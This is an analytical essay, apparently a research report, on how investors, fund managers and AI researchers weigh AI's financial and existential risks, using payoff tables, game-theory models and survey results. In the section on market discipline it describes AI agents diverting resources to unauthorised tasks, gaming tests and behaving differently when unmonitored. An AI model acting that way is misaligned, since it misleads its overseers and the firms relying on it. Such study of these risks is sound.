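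If investors counted the value of other people's lives, reducing the danger would be worth far more to them. If a one-percentage-point cut in the danger is worth $100,000 per person, it is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States, or nearly twenty times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. In an article for Stanford's business school, Dave Gilson (2026) reports Jones's estimates of how much the country should spend on reducing the danger. Over ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. Yet in about a third of them it was zero, because the danger was negligible or the spending would not have reduced it. So even someone who values lives highly needs to know whether a particular delay would reduce the danger.

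### Accidents that markets survive

A recoverable accident damages the company but leaves the alternative investment's value intact, so it counts fully in the choice between them. A 25% chance of a ban that makes the AI stake worthless would lower the stake's expected return to 1.5, the same as the fund's. A catastrophe with the same probability would also lower the fund's expected return, to 1.13, leaving the stake ahead at 1.50.

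A ban that destroys the AI company would cost the pension scheme 5% of its portfolio, but an investor who owns only that company would lose everything, just as they would if the world ended. A delay that only cut the chance of such a ban from 10% to 9% would no longer appeal to the scheme, because it would pay 0.25% of its portfolio for a gain of about 0.06%. Diversified owners have more financial reason than concentrated owners to worry about catastrophes, but less reason to worry about one company's accidents.

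Insurance can cover only a little of this risk. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI-related risks through the broker Aon, though the true figure may be lower. That is about 0.02% of the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued the company a year later. Insurance executives said their industry lacked the capacity to cover the large losses that AI models could cause in many places at once, so shareholders will bear most of the cost of a serious accident.

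One company's accident can also harm its competitors. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and public opposition to nuclear power grew across the United States. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a similar AI accident could devastate the industry. A developer that spends less on safety keeps the savings, but its competitors share the damage if an accident follows, so each developer is likely to take too little care. A safety rule that bound all of them might raise their profits as well as protect the public. An investor who owns several developers should therefore be more willing to support such a rule than an investor who owns only one.

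Alignment can also pay for itself, because customers prefer a product that does what they ask. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models how far this incentive goes. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. For instance, a coding agent might work on passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The diversion reduces the firm's income, so its owner has a reason to want an aligned agent.

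In the model, falling wages also limit how much capacity agents divert. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because agents give some weight to profit, they divert less.

But diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits all firms. Each investor treats that probability as fixed because her own purchase hardly changes it, so investors together may buy more AI capacity than is good for them. Pinter finds that people could gain if all firms shifted a little spending from capacity to verification, meaning checks that reduce the agents' incentive to divert. The result doesn't always hold, since in a version of the model with two industries, one of them can have too little AI. To put numbers into the model, he asked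 AI systems for plausible values. Their central answers implied that the common risk currently adds little to diversion, but these answers are guesses.

Companies also have the strongest commercial incentive to fix failures that customers notice. A buyer soon learns that a coding agent leaves bugs behind, but she may never find out that it would behave differently if nobody were monitoring it, so she won't pay extra to fix that fault.

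### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not pace alone and wants the whole industry to pace. Gilson quotes Jones, who calls the race between AI companies "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none raced.

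Whether the race fits this description depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose two equal companies each choose whether to race or to pace. If no catastrophe happens, each is worth $100 billion if both pace and $110 billion if both race. If only one races, it is worth $130 billion and the other $80 billion. A catastrophe would make both companies worthless. It can happen only if at least one company races, and it is equally likely whether one races or both do. The table gives each company's expected value in billions of dollars.

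| Chance of catastrophe if either races | Both pace | It races, rival paces | It paces, rival races | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 | 123.5 | 76 | 104.5 |
| 15% | 100 | 110.5 | 68 | 93.5 |
| 30% | 100 | 91 | 56 | 77 |

At a 15% chance of catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A company gains by racing whether its rival paces (110.5 against 100) or races (93.5 against 68), but if both race, each gets 93.5 instead of the 100 it would get if both paced. At 5%, both companies do better when both race than when both pace, which game theorists call a Deadlock. Their shareholders face no dilemma, although everyone else is still exposed to the danger. At 30%, a company whose rival paces does better by pacing too, so neither has a reason to break an agreement, but each needs assurance that the other will keep it. With these figures, the prisoner's dilemma exists only when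 the chance of catastrophe is between about 9% and 23%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that changes in the same way. In a single round, two players earn 2 points each if both develop unsafely and 1 point each if both develop safely, which makes the round a Deadlock. Over the whole game, unsafe players also run a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones once the risk exceeds about 13%.

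Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Racing to Ruin* with a more detailed model, in which two firms profit from better technology but may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is small compared with the gain from improving the technology further, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is large, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

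The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men meant it, they believe they are in the bottom row of the table, where a company that is sure its rival will pause doesn't want to cheat. But they may not have meant it, since a chief executive risks little by favouring a pause that he doesn't expect to happen.

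Even in the bottom row, the companies may fail to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that both may race until disaster strikes if one learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or strongly suspects that the rival never will. Faster information doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

Two months later, the same economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, profit-seeking firms always race when the danger is low, may either race or pace themselves when it is intermediate, and can sustain pacing but not a permanent race when it is high. Pacing becomes easier if safety research advances faster or if firms care about the harm to society as well as their own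 losses. It becomes harder if firms can hide their best models for a time, because a firm that cheats can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

In this model, firms that discount future profits less are also more willing to pace. This suggests that a venture fund that must sell its shares by 2034 would push a company harder to race than a pension scheme would, though the model does not include investors.

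An investor who owned equal parts of both companies in the table would prefer that both pace in the lower two rows. At 15%, the two companies are worth $200 billion together if both pace, $187 billion if both race and $178.5 billion if only one does. Amazon has some of this incentive because it owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has no vote at Anthropic and also gains from renting out the computers that a race requires. Competition law might also stop a common owner from slowing two rivals down. If critics are right that pacing would mainly protect the profits of today's leading companies, an investor could welcome an industry-wide slowdown without believing in the danger.

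In every row of the table, a company whose rival races should race as well, because the danger exists either way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this step in the usual argument, holding that racing makes opponents more likely to race and leaves everyone less time for caution, so even a self-interested party may do better by holding back. The objection is strongest when the rival has not yet decided whether to race. Racing can also seem more attractive than the table suggests because, as Jones describes it, each company thinks it may be safer than the others and so ought to take part. An investor who believes this of Anthropic or OpenAI could expect her money to reduce the danger, but the rival's investors may believe the same about their own company.

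### Why a pessimist might buy

One reason some people who fear AI might buy shares in the companies that develop it is to insure themselves against losing their income. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, models this motive in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper AI agents wrote from his outline. He supposes that each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. The household will pay extra for AI shares because they do best when it most needs the money.

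With a 1% yearly chance of the leap, investors in the model pay 26.5 times the annual dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. If a fifth of such leaps cause extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The gap narrows because AI shares serve as a hedge, and a hedge is worthless if nobody survives to use it. So in this model, unlike in the example of the stake and the fund, a higher chance of extinction makes AI shares relatively less attractive, even to someone who cares only about money.

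Chen warns that one of the paper's propositions, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The price calculations don't depend on that proposition, but they do depend on figures chosen for illustration. If the yearly chance is set at 0.1%, for example, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is only 1.1 times that of other shares. High prices for AI shares don't show that investors are hedging, since optimism about profits would also raise them. The hedge also works only if the gains go to companies whose shares the household can buy. Someone who loses her job to a company that doesn't exist yet will get little help from owning shares in today's leading AI companies.

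Philanthropists have a different motive, which Brigitte Roth Tran, another Federal Reserve economist, calls mission hedging. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), she argues that a foundation may do more good by investing extra money in the companies it opposes. For example, a charity that fights lung cancer could buy tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares rise, and the charity has more money when there are more smokers to help. The charity loses money if smoking declines, but it also needs less money then.

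Suppose a donor to AI safety research thinks that fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. A dollar in AI shares becomes $3.00 if progress is fast and $0.50 if it is slow, while a dollar in an ordinary fund becomes $1.75 either way. Both investments average $1.75. But if a donated dollar does two units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, the AI shares produce 3.25 units on average and the fund 2.63.

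This reasoning holds only if the donor can sell in time and the money is still useful by then. In Roth Tran's model, the foundation learns how bad things are and then spends its endowment to improve them. Fast progress in AI might leave little time between the rise in share prices and the harm. Other donors who own AI shares would become rich at the same time, so an extra dollar might do less good than the example assumes. A donor who thinks safety research is most useful now should spend the money rather than invest it.

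A third motive is influence. Roth Tran notes that, under the US rules of the time, someone who had held $2,000 worth of a company's shares for a year could put a proposal to the other shareholders. Influence may therefore explain a small holding, but it may explain a large one only if votes or a board seat come with it.

One objection to all three motives is that buying the shares may speed up the harm. This objection is strongest when the company itself sells the shares, because money from a private funding round or a public offering can go straight into computing power. Someone who buys an existing share on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, but she can still help the company indirectly. If her purchase raises the share price, the company can raise more money at a lower cost.

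For most foundations this indirect effect is probably tiny. Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors must account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before they can make it adopt cleaner technology. Researchers disagree about whether the boycott of companies that did business in apartheid South Africa lowered share prices at all. The American Economic Association's (2019) summary of Roth Tran's work also reports little evidence that a single foundation's trades on the stock exchange affect a company's finances. None of this evidence covers the private rounds through which OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their early money. In those rounds, an investor's refusal could leave a company short of money unless another investor stepped in.

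A commenter on a post by Benjamin Todd on the Effective Altruism Forum urged AI-safety donors to sell their shares in AI companies, whatever the case for mission hedging. The commenter argued that the shares create a conflict of interest, because donors who own them might support safety work only if it didn't threaten the companies' profits. Roth Tran suggests that a foundation could instead hold other shares that rise and fall with the harmful activity but don't promote it. That might ease the conflict, but the hedge would be less exact.

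### Why reasonable people accept different risks

Two people can agree about every probability and still disagree about whether to continue using AI. Jones shows how in a model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use, and society must decide how long to use it. He estimates that a year of life is worth about six times the average American's yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of yearly consumption and an expected loss worth 6% (1% of six times yearly consumption), so society should continue. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and society should stop at once.

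As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. With a risk aversion of 1, society continues for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2, it stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a chance of about 4%.

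In a second version of the model, society faces the danger only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction society should accept in return for different benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

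For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little extra danger, because they soon have nearly all the benefit that consumption can bring. Longer lives justify much more danger, so someone who expects AI to cure cancer may accept a risk that someone who expects it only to make people richer would reject, even if they agree about how likely extinction is. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so in the model they should accept more danger than rich people with the same risk aversion.

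Jones invented the yearly probabilities for illustration and left out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the danger. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would think the first is much worse because it could end human history, so they would accept less danger than the table allows. In the model, society decides for all its members together. An investor in OpenAI can accept the danger for herself, but if her money adds to it, people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk will bear it too.

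## What surveys and interviews of investors show

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of venture investors when they expect transformative AI, whether they think its developers can keep it aligned, or how likely they think it is to cause human extinction. Pollsters have asked AI researchers similar questions, but they have asked fund managers and economists mainly about financial losses, and a few dozen venture investors about the milder topic of responsible AI. A survey that filled this gap would need to ask investors for dates and probabilities, and whether those beliefs change what they buy.

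Some venture investors may have no numerical forecasts about AI. *The impact of artificial intelligence on venture capital*, based on interviews with practitioners who are adopting AI tools, finds that the tools help investors find and vet deals faster, but that people still make the final decision. They rely on gut feeling and on conviction that comes partly from their dealings with others. An investor can therefore buy a stake in an AI developer because its founders impressed her, without ever estimating when AI will be able to do most office work. If a pollster asked her for a date, she might make one up.

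### Venture investors on "responsible AI"

The closest thing to the missing survey is *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026). Reframe Venture, a network for responsible investment, and two partner organisations surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Over 90% saw major investment opportunities in products that make AI more trustworthy, such as systems for checking and governing it.

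Far fewer respondents (14%, or about eight people) rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by the survey's lead researcher. Some 27% thought their firm had enough expertise. The industry association UK Private Capital (2026) adds that fewer than half consider responsible AI at all when examining a company before investing.

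84% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential for "disempowering its human users". ImpactAlpha presents this as a practical and social problem of human agency, alongside security and transparency. For example, a nurse who stops questioning a diagnostic program has lost some power in this sense, and her hospital can restore it by changing its rules. The figure therefore isn't evidence that venture investors expect AI systems to take power from humanity.

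The sample also leans towards people who already care about the subject. Reframe Venture recruited through an open call in its newsletter. It had 50 responses when it published the call towards the end of 2025, hoped for 100, and finished with 56. Investors who read a newsletter about responsible investment are presumably more likely than others to believe that responsibility pays. The organisers offer training and tools for assessing AI companies, so they benefit if investors value responsible AI but don't know how to judge it. Still, the low scores respondents gave their own firms are fairly credible, because few people understate their own abilities.

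A related survey covered limited partners, the pension funds, endowments and others whose money venture funds invest. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of them considered the "negative externalities" of data and AI technology a significant long-term investment risk. Negative externalities are harms to outsiders, such as a loss of privacy. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* appears to report the same result, but says that three in four limited partners were concerned about the "systemic risks" that AI poses across their portfolios. A systemic risk threatens a whole system, so someone who read only this version could think these investors feared a financial crisis or worse.

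### What fund managers and economists mean by AI risk

Every month Bank of America surveys managers of large funds, which mostly hold listed shares and bonds. Its November 2026 survey ran from the 6th to the 12th. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports that 193 people took part, and 169 of them answered the questions about the world economy. Those 169 manage $461 billion.

BofA asked fund managers to name the biggest tail risk for markets, meaning an unlikely event that would cause large losses. According to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026), 34% chose an "AI bubble" and 31% chose a credit event at the AI hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Both are financial risks, since investors lose money when prices fall after a bubble or when a borrower can't repay. Neither requires an AI system to do anything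 its users didn't intend, so it would be accurate but misleading to add the two figures and report that two-thirds of fund managers see AI as the biggest danger.

The share of managers who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Just over half expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and 38% picked hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a systemic credit crisis. Only 3%, however, expected a recession in the next year.

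These answers are weak evidence of how capable the managers expect AI to become. Ruth, who expects a great deal from AI but little profit for its developers, could sensibly choose "AI bubble", and so could someone who thinks AI will never become very capable.

The answers also change quickly. Kommersant's *Bank of America* reports that the share of managers naming an AI bubble rose from 23% in October to 34% in November, while the share naming a disorderly rise in bond yields fell from about a third to 13%. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* notes that semiconductor stocks had fallen 27% since early October. The managers were probably responding to prices, since their views of AI's long-run effects are unlikely to have changed that much in a month.

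A year earlier, 45% had named an AI bubble as the biggest risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*. In 2026, some managers who worried about AI spending chose the credit event instead, so the lower figure doesn't mean that managers had become less worried about that spending.

Economists who work for financial firms have similar concerns. SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, surveyed chief economists in mid-2026. Its *Resilient Growth Meets Rising Uncertainty* reports that they ranked AI-related capital spending first among the things that might make growth stronger than expected. Bursa's *The Biggest Risks to the US Economy in 2026* reports that their greatest concern was a correction in AI investment. AI spending supports growth, so growth would suffer if the spending stopped.

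The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, regularly polls academic economists. Its September poll was about the economic risks of AI, and Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* describes it as asking whether the industry "is concentrating risk". Duncan Weldon's column introducing the poll, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), opens with Anthropic employees' warnings and P(doom), a common name for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Weldon then sets extinction aside and discusses the risks of overvalued shares and an economy that depends too heavily on AI spending.

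Weldon also describes how investors' main worry about AI changed within about two years. At first they feared that the technology wouldn't work well enough to repay what companies had spent on it. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked too well, and shares in software companies plummeted. By September they were worrying about valuations. Answers to a survey question about "AI risk" would therefore have referred to three different fears, depending on when investors were asked.

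In an earlier Clark Center poll, described in the Clark Center Forum's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, finance experts considered a scenario closer to transformative AI, in which AI makes services much more productive over the next five years. Most were unconvinced that this would substantially reduce the stock-market value of firms with many white-collar employees. The question assumed the productivity gains, so the answers don't show how likely the experts thought those gains were.

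### Why investors leave catastrophe off the list

In September 2026, after people inside Anthropic had warned that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, an Axios reporter asked people in finance whether this worried investors (Peck 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said no, and that the end of civilisation didn't tend to come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. He suggested that the danger might help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

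Both men are analysts, so they were describing other people's beliefs. The two investors Peck quotes were less dismissive. Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a share of the company, diluting their own. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert, worried much more about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity, citing CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update.

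Malek is worried about recoverable accidents, and his answer doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He may think it very unlikely, or he may ignore it because, as Peck concludes, existential risk is hard to hedge. He may also feel that a chief investment officer should talk to reporters about investments rather than catastrophes.

### What AI researchers say when asked directly

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers about extinction in several surveys. In September 2026 it published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on answers from December 2024. In one question, it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.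 When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

Researchers and investors answered different questions, so this doesn't show that researchers are more frightened. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. The two samples differ, but the questions probably explain much of the gap between 51% and 3%. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. Bank of America asked fund managers for their biggest worry, so few would probably have named extinction even if half of them had put its chance at 10%.

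The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the subject stays the same. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, five years earlier than in 2023. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a median date of 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the answers are hard to reconcile, and the organisers don't know why they differ so much. A pension scheme that pays people until 2080 would plan differently depending on which date it used.

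Answers about extinction have been steadier. In reply to critics, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four versions of the question gave similar results in 2023: the median was 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. Researchers who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, and another 34% preferred slower progress.

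Other surveys count financial losses as well as deaths when they define a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would together lose $100 billion if they wrote off about a seventh of their planned capital spending for 2026. Many of the fund managers surveyed by Bank of America are worried about losses that would count as catastrophic under this definition.

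### Who answers and what they might gain

People who respond to a survey can differ from those who ignore it. Suppose a pollster writes to 1,000 venture investors, of whom 200 think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. If 20% of those 200 reply but only 10% of the other 800 do, she receives 40 replies from worried investors and 80 from the rest. She would report that a third of venture investors are worried, when the true share is a fifth.

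The AI Impacts survey could have this bias, because only about 10% of the people invited responded. In 2023 the organisers found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But such a check can only use what is known about the people who didn't reply, such as where they work, and that rarely includes their opinions about extinction. The organisers also think the survey has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruits from.

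Who runs a survey can affect who answers it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics who dislike the focus on existential risk and link it to effective altruism. Grace told the magazine that criticism of her group as effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". People who share the critics' view might ignore the invitation, just as people uninterested in responsible investment might ignore Reframe Venture's newsletter.

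The audience at a public Harvard event about AI's existential risk is an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Small changes in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be unusually worried about the risk.

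Investors may also have reasons not to be fully candid. About half of the venture investors in the Reframe Venture survey expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised money, which gave them a reason to appear responsible. Anonymity weakens that motive, but Peck's interviewees spoke under their own names. A chief investment officer who told a reporter that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, for example, would have to explain to his clients why he owned AI shares.

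Fund managers have a different incentive to misstate their views, because traders use Bank of America's survey as a signal. Mint reports that the bank's strategist thought the November answers didn't show enough fear to make it a good time to buy. By that reasoning, gloomier answers would encourage people to buy, so a manager who already owned technology shares might gain by exaggerating his worries. But this incentive is probably weak, because one manager among 169 respondents can hardly change the result.

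### What the missing survey would have to ask

Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, argues that few investors have worked out their beliefs about AI and even fewer have written them down. This is his impression rather than a count, based partly on a large investor conference in October 2026, where he heard many calls for companies to adopt AI policies but little about what the policies should contain. That same month, investors with more than $11 trillion in assets issued a joint statement of what they expected from companies on AI governance, including board oversight. Caldecott points out that they avoided the questions on which investors disagree, such as whether the most capable models should be open.

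His project, Silicon Boundaries, offers investors fifteen such questions, each with two possible answers. Five are about the most capable models, including whether progress should slow down and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Three are about the concentration of power, and seven are about how people use AI. The project also describes seven typical sets of beliefs, such as "safety first" and "growth first", which it derived from public debate rather than from investors' answers.

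These questions would be a useful start, but many of them are about what should happen rather than what investors expect. An investor might want slower progress because she thinks the chance of extinction is 30%, or because she thinks it is 2% and finds that unacceptable. The missing survey would need separate questions about investors' forecasts, values and investment decisions.

| Question | What the answer would help to separate |
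| --- | --- |
| How likely is transformative AI by 2035, and by 2050? | Doubts about AI's capability from doubts about its timing |
| If it arrives, how likely are today's leading developers to keep much of the profit? | Belief in the technology from belief in the companies |
| How likely is an accident that halves one developer's value within five years? | Recoverable accidents from catastrophes |
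| How likely is AI to cause human extinction this century? | Extinction from financial losses and from reliance on AI at work |
| What would you have bought or sold last year if you had thought extinction ten times as likely? | Disbelief in the danger from a belief that it doesn't affect investments |
| How much of your fund, and of your own wealth, is in AI companies? | Buyers from people who stayed out |

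A survey of investors should also ask how much they know about AI safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with this research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Not knowing the research might make people complacent, or people who aren't worried might not bother to read it. A single survey couldn't show which was true of investors, but it could show whether their familiarity with the research is related to their concern.

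Existing surveys can't be used to compare investors' expectations with those of other groups, because the groups weren't asked the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey that asked the same questions of 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, but investors were not a separate group. Adding them would show whether they expect more from AI than economists do.

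The choice of investors would matter as much as the questions. A few dozen firms supplied most of the venture capital in OpenAI and Anthropic, and a random sample of all venture investors would include hardly any partners at those firms. The pollster would need to seek out people who invested in the two companies and people who had the chance but declined. If Miller is right that the most optimistic minority sets the price, the average belief of all venture investors would explain little about the developers' valuations, and comparing those who bought with those who declined would explain more.

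## What prominent investors say, and what they have bought

Several prominent investors have published their views on AI, and some of their purchases are on record. These investors are unusually rich, early or outspoken, so they don't represent investors in general. Their statements also need to be checked against what they own. In October 2025 Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". The praise may have been sincere, but it was also good for his firm, which had invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Purchases are stronger evidence of what investors believe because they put money at risk, but people can buy the same share for very different reasons.

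### Andreessen and the case against restrictions

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued against slowing AI down in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because a program isn't alive and has no evolved drive to survive. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. If both claims are true, slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths without averting a catastrophe.

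The first claim is the weaker one. Most people who fear losing control of AI worry that a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal would work around anyone who tried to stop it, and they don't think it would have to be alive or hostile to do so. Andreessen tends to explain these people's motives instead of answering their arguments. Fisher and Severini quote him dividing them into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", which leaves out people who are both well informed and sincere.

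Others oppose restrictions because they expect AI to be very powerful. David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised the White House on AI, wrote in August 2026 that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". According to Fortune (2026), he called a licensing agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and argued that it would delay models for testing while China carried on. Fortune's reporter replied that Sacks was offering a false choice, since other industries have safety rules and still thrive.

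Adekoya (2025), a review of four venture firms, describes a related argument from a16z that open AI systems are safer because many people can help build safeguards. The argument works for faults that someone can repair after release, but less well for a dangerous ability in a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the copies back.

Andreessen's holdings fit his views fairly well. His firm, a16z, manages over $100 billion, and the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that it has billions in AI start-ups such as the coding company Cursor. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would hurt such start-ups much more than it would hurt Google. But a16z was an early investor in OpenAI, which might profit from rules that kept newcomers out.

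Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who led Anthropic's first funding round, explains such views differently. He thinks venture investors tend to deny the danger because they almost never meet a start-up that could do more harm than good, and so don't treat AI as an exception. He adds that an investor who isn't sure whether her companies help or harm the world will find it harder to raise money. Tallinn opposes the views he is explaining, but his explanation would apply to honest investors as well as cynical ones.

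### Son, Aschenbrenner and the bet on superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, told shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. He described it as 10,000 times smarter than people and expected it within about ten years. In 2025 he said he wanted SoftBank to become its leading provider. SoftBank invested about $30 billion in OpenAI that year and committed another $30 billion in February 2026.

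To help pay for this, SoftBank sold all its shares in Nvidia in October 2025 for $5.8 billion. Son, who had called Nvidia undervalued a year earlier, said he hadn't wanted to sell a single share but needed the money for OpenAI. If that is true, the sale is evidence that he preferred OpenAI to Nvidia, but not that he had become more pessimistic about AI.

Son's spending makes his forecast more credible. But SoftBank borrows heavily, and its lenders and shareholders are more patient if they believe him. He has also invested heavily in an ambitious vision before and been wrong, losing SoftBank more than $10 billion on the office-rental company WeWork.

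Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI, reached a similar forecast by extrapolating trends. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that AI systems would then automate AI research, and that superintelligence could follow within a few years. He expected the largest training clusters to cost a trillion dollars by 2030 and electricity to become a bottleneck. He also warned that controlling such systems was an unsolved problem.

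He started an investment fund the same year, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Its filings that year listed chipmakers, power suppliers and companies that run data centres, which is consistent with the essay. But someone who thought AGI was decades away could have bought the same shares if they expected Amazon and Google to keep building data centres for another three years. The filings are also incomplete, because US rules require large managers to disclose their US-listed shares and options each quarter, but not their short positions or most private stakes.

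### How worried backers paid for Anthropic's first rounds

Anthropic raised its first round, in 2021, from a small group of investors. The EA Forum lists Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation since renamed Polaris Ventures. Tallinn believes Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount from venture firms, perhaps at a better price, but didn't want the profit motive to influence their early strategy much.

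Tallinn had long worried about AI and co-founded two organisations that study threats to humanity, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. In 2020 he gave humanity a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which relays CNBC's reporting. The same article reports that people familiar with the Anthropic investment said he hadn't expected a profit. In 2023 he told Semafor, for *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He also said that "Plan A failed" because AI companies worried in private but avoided acting in public.

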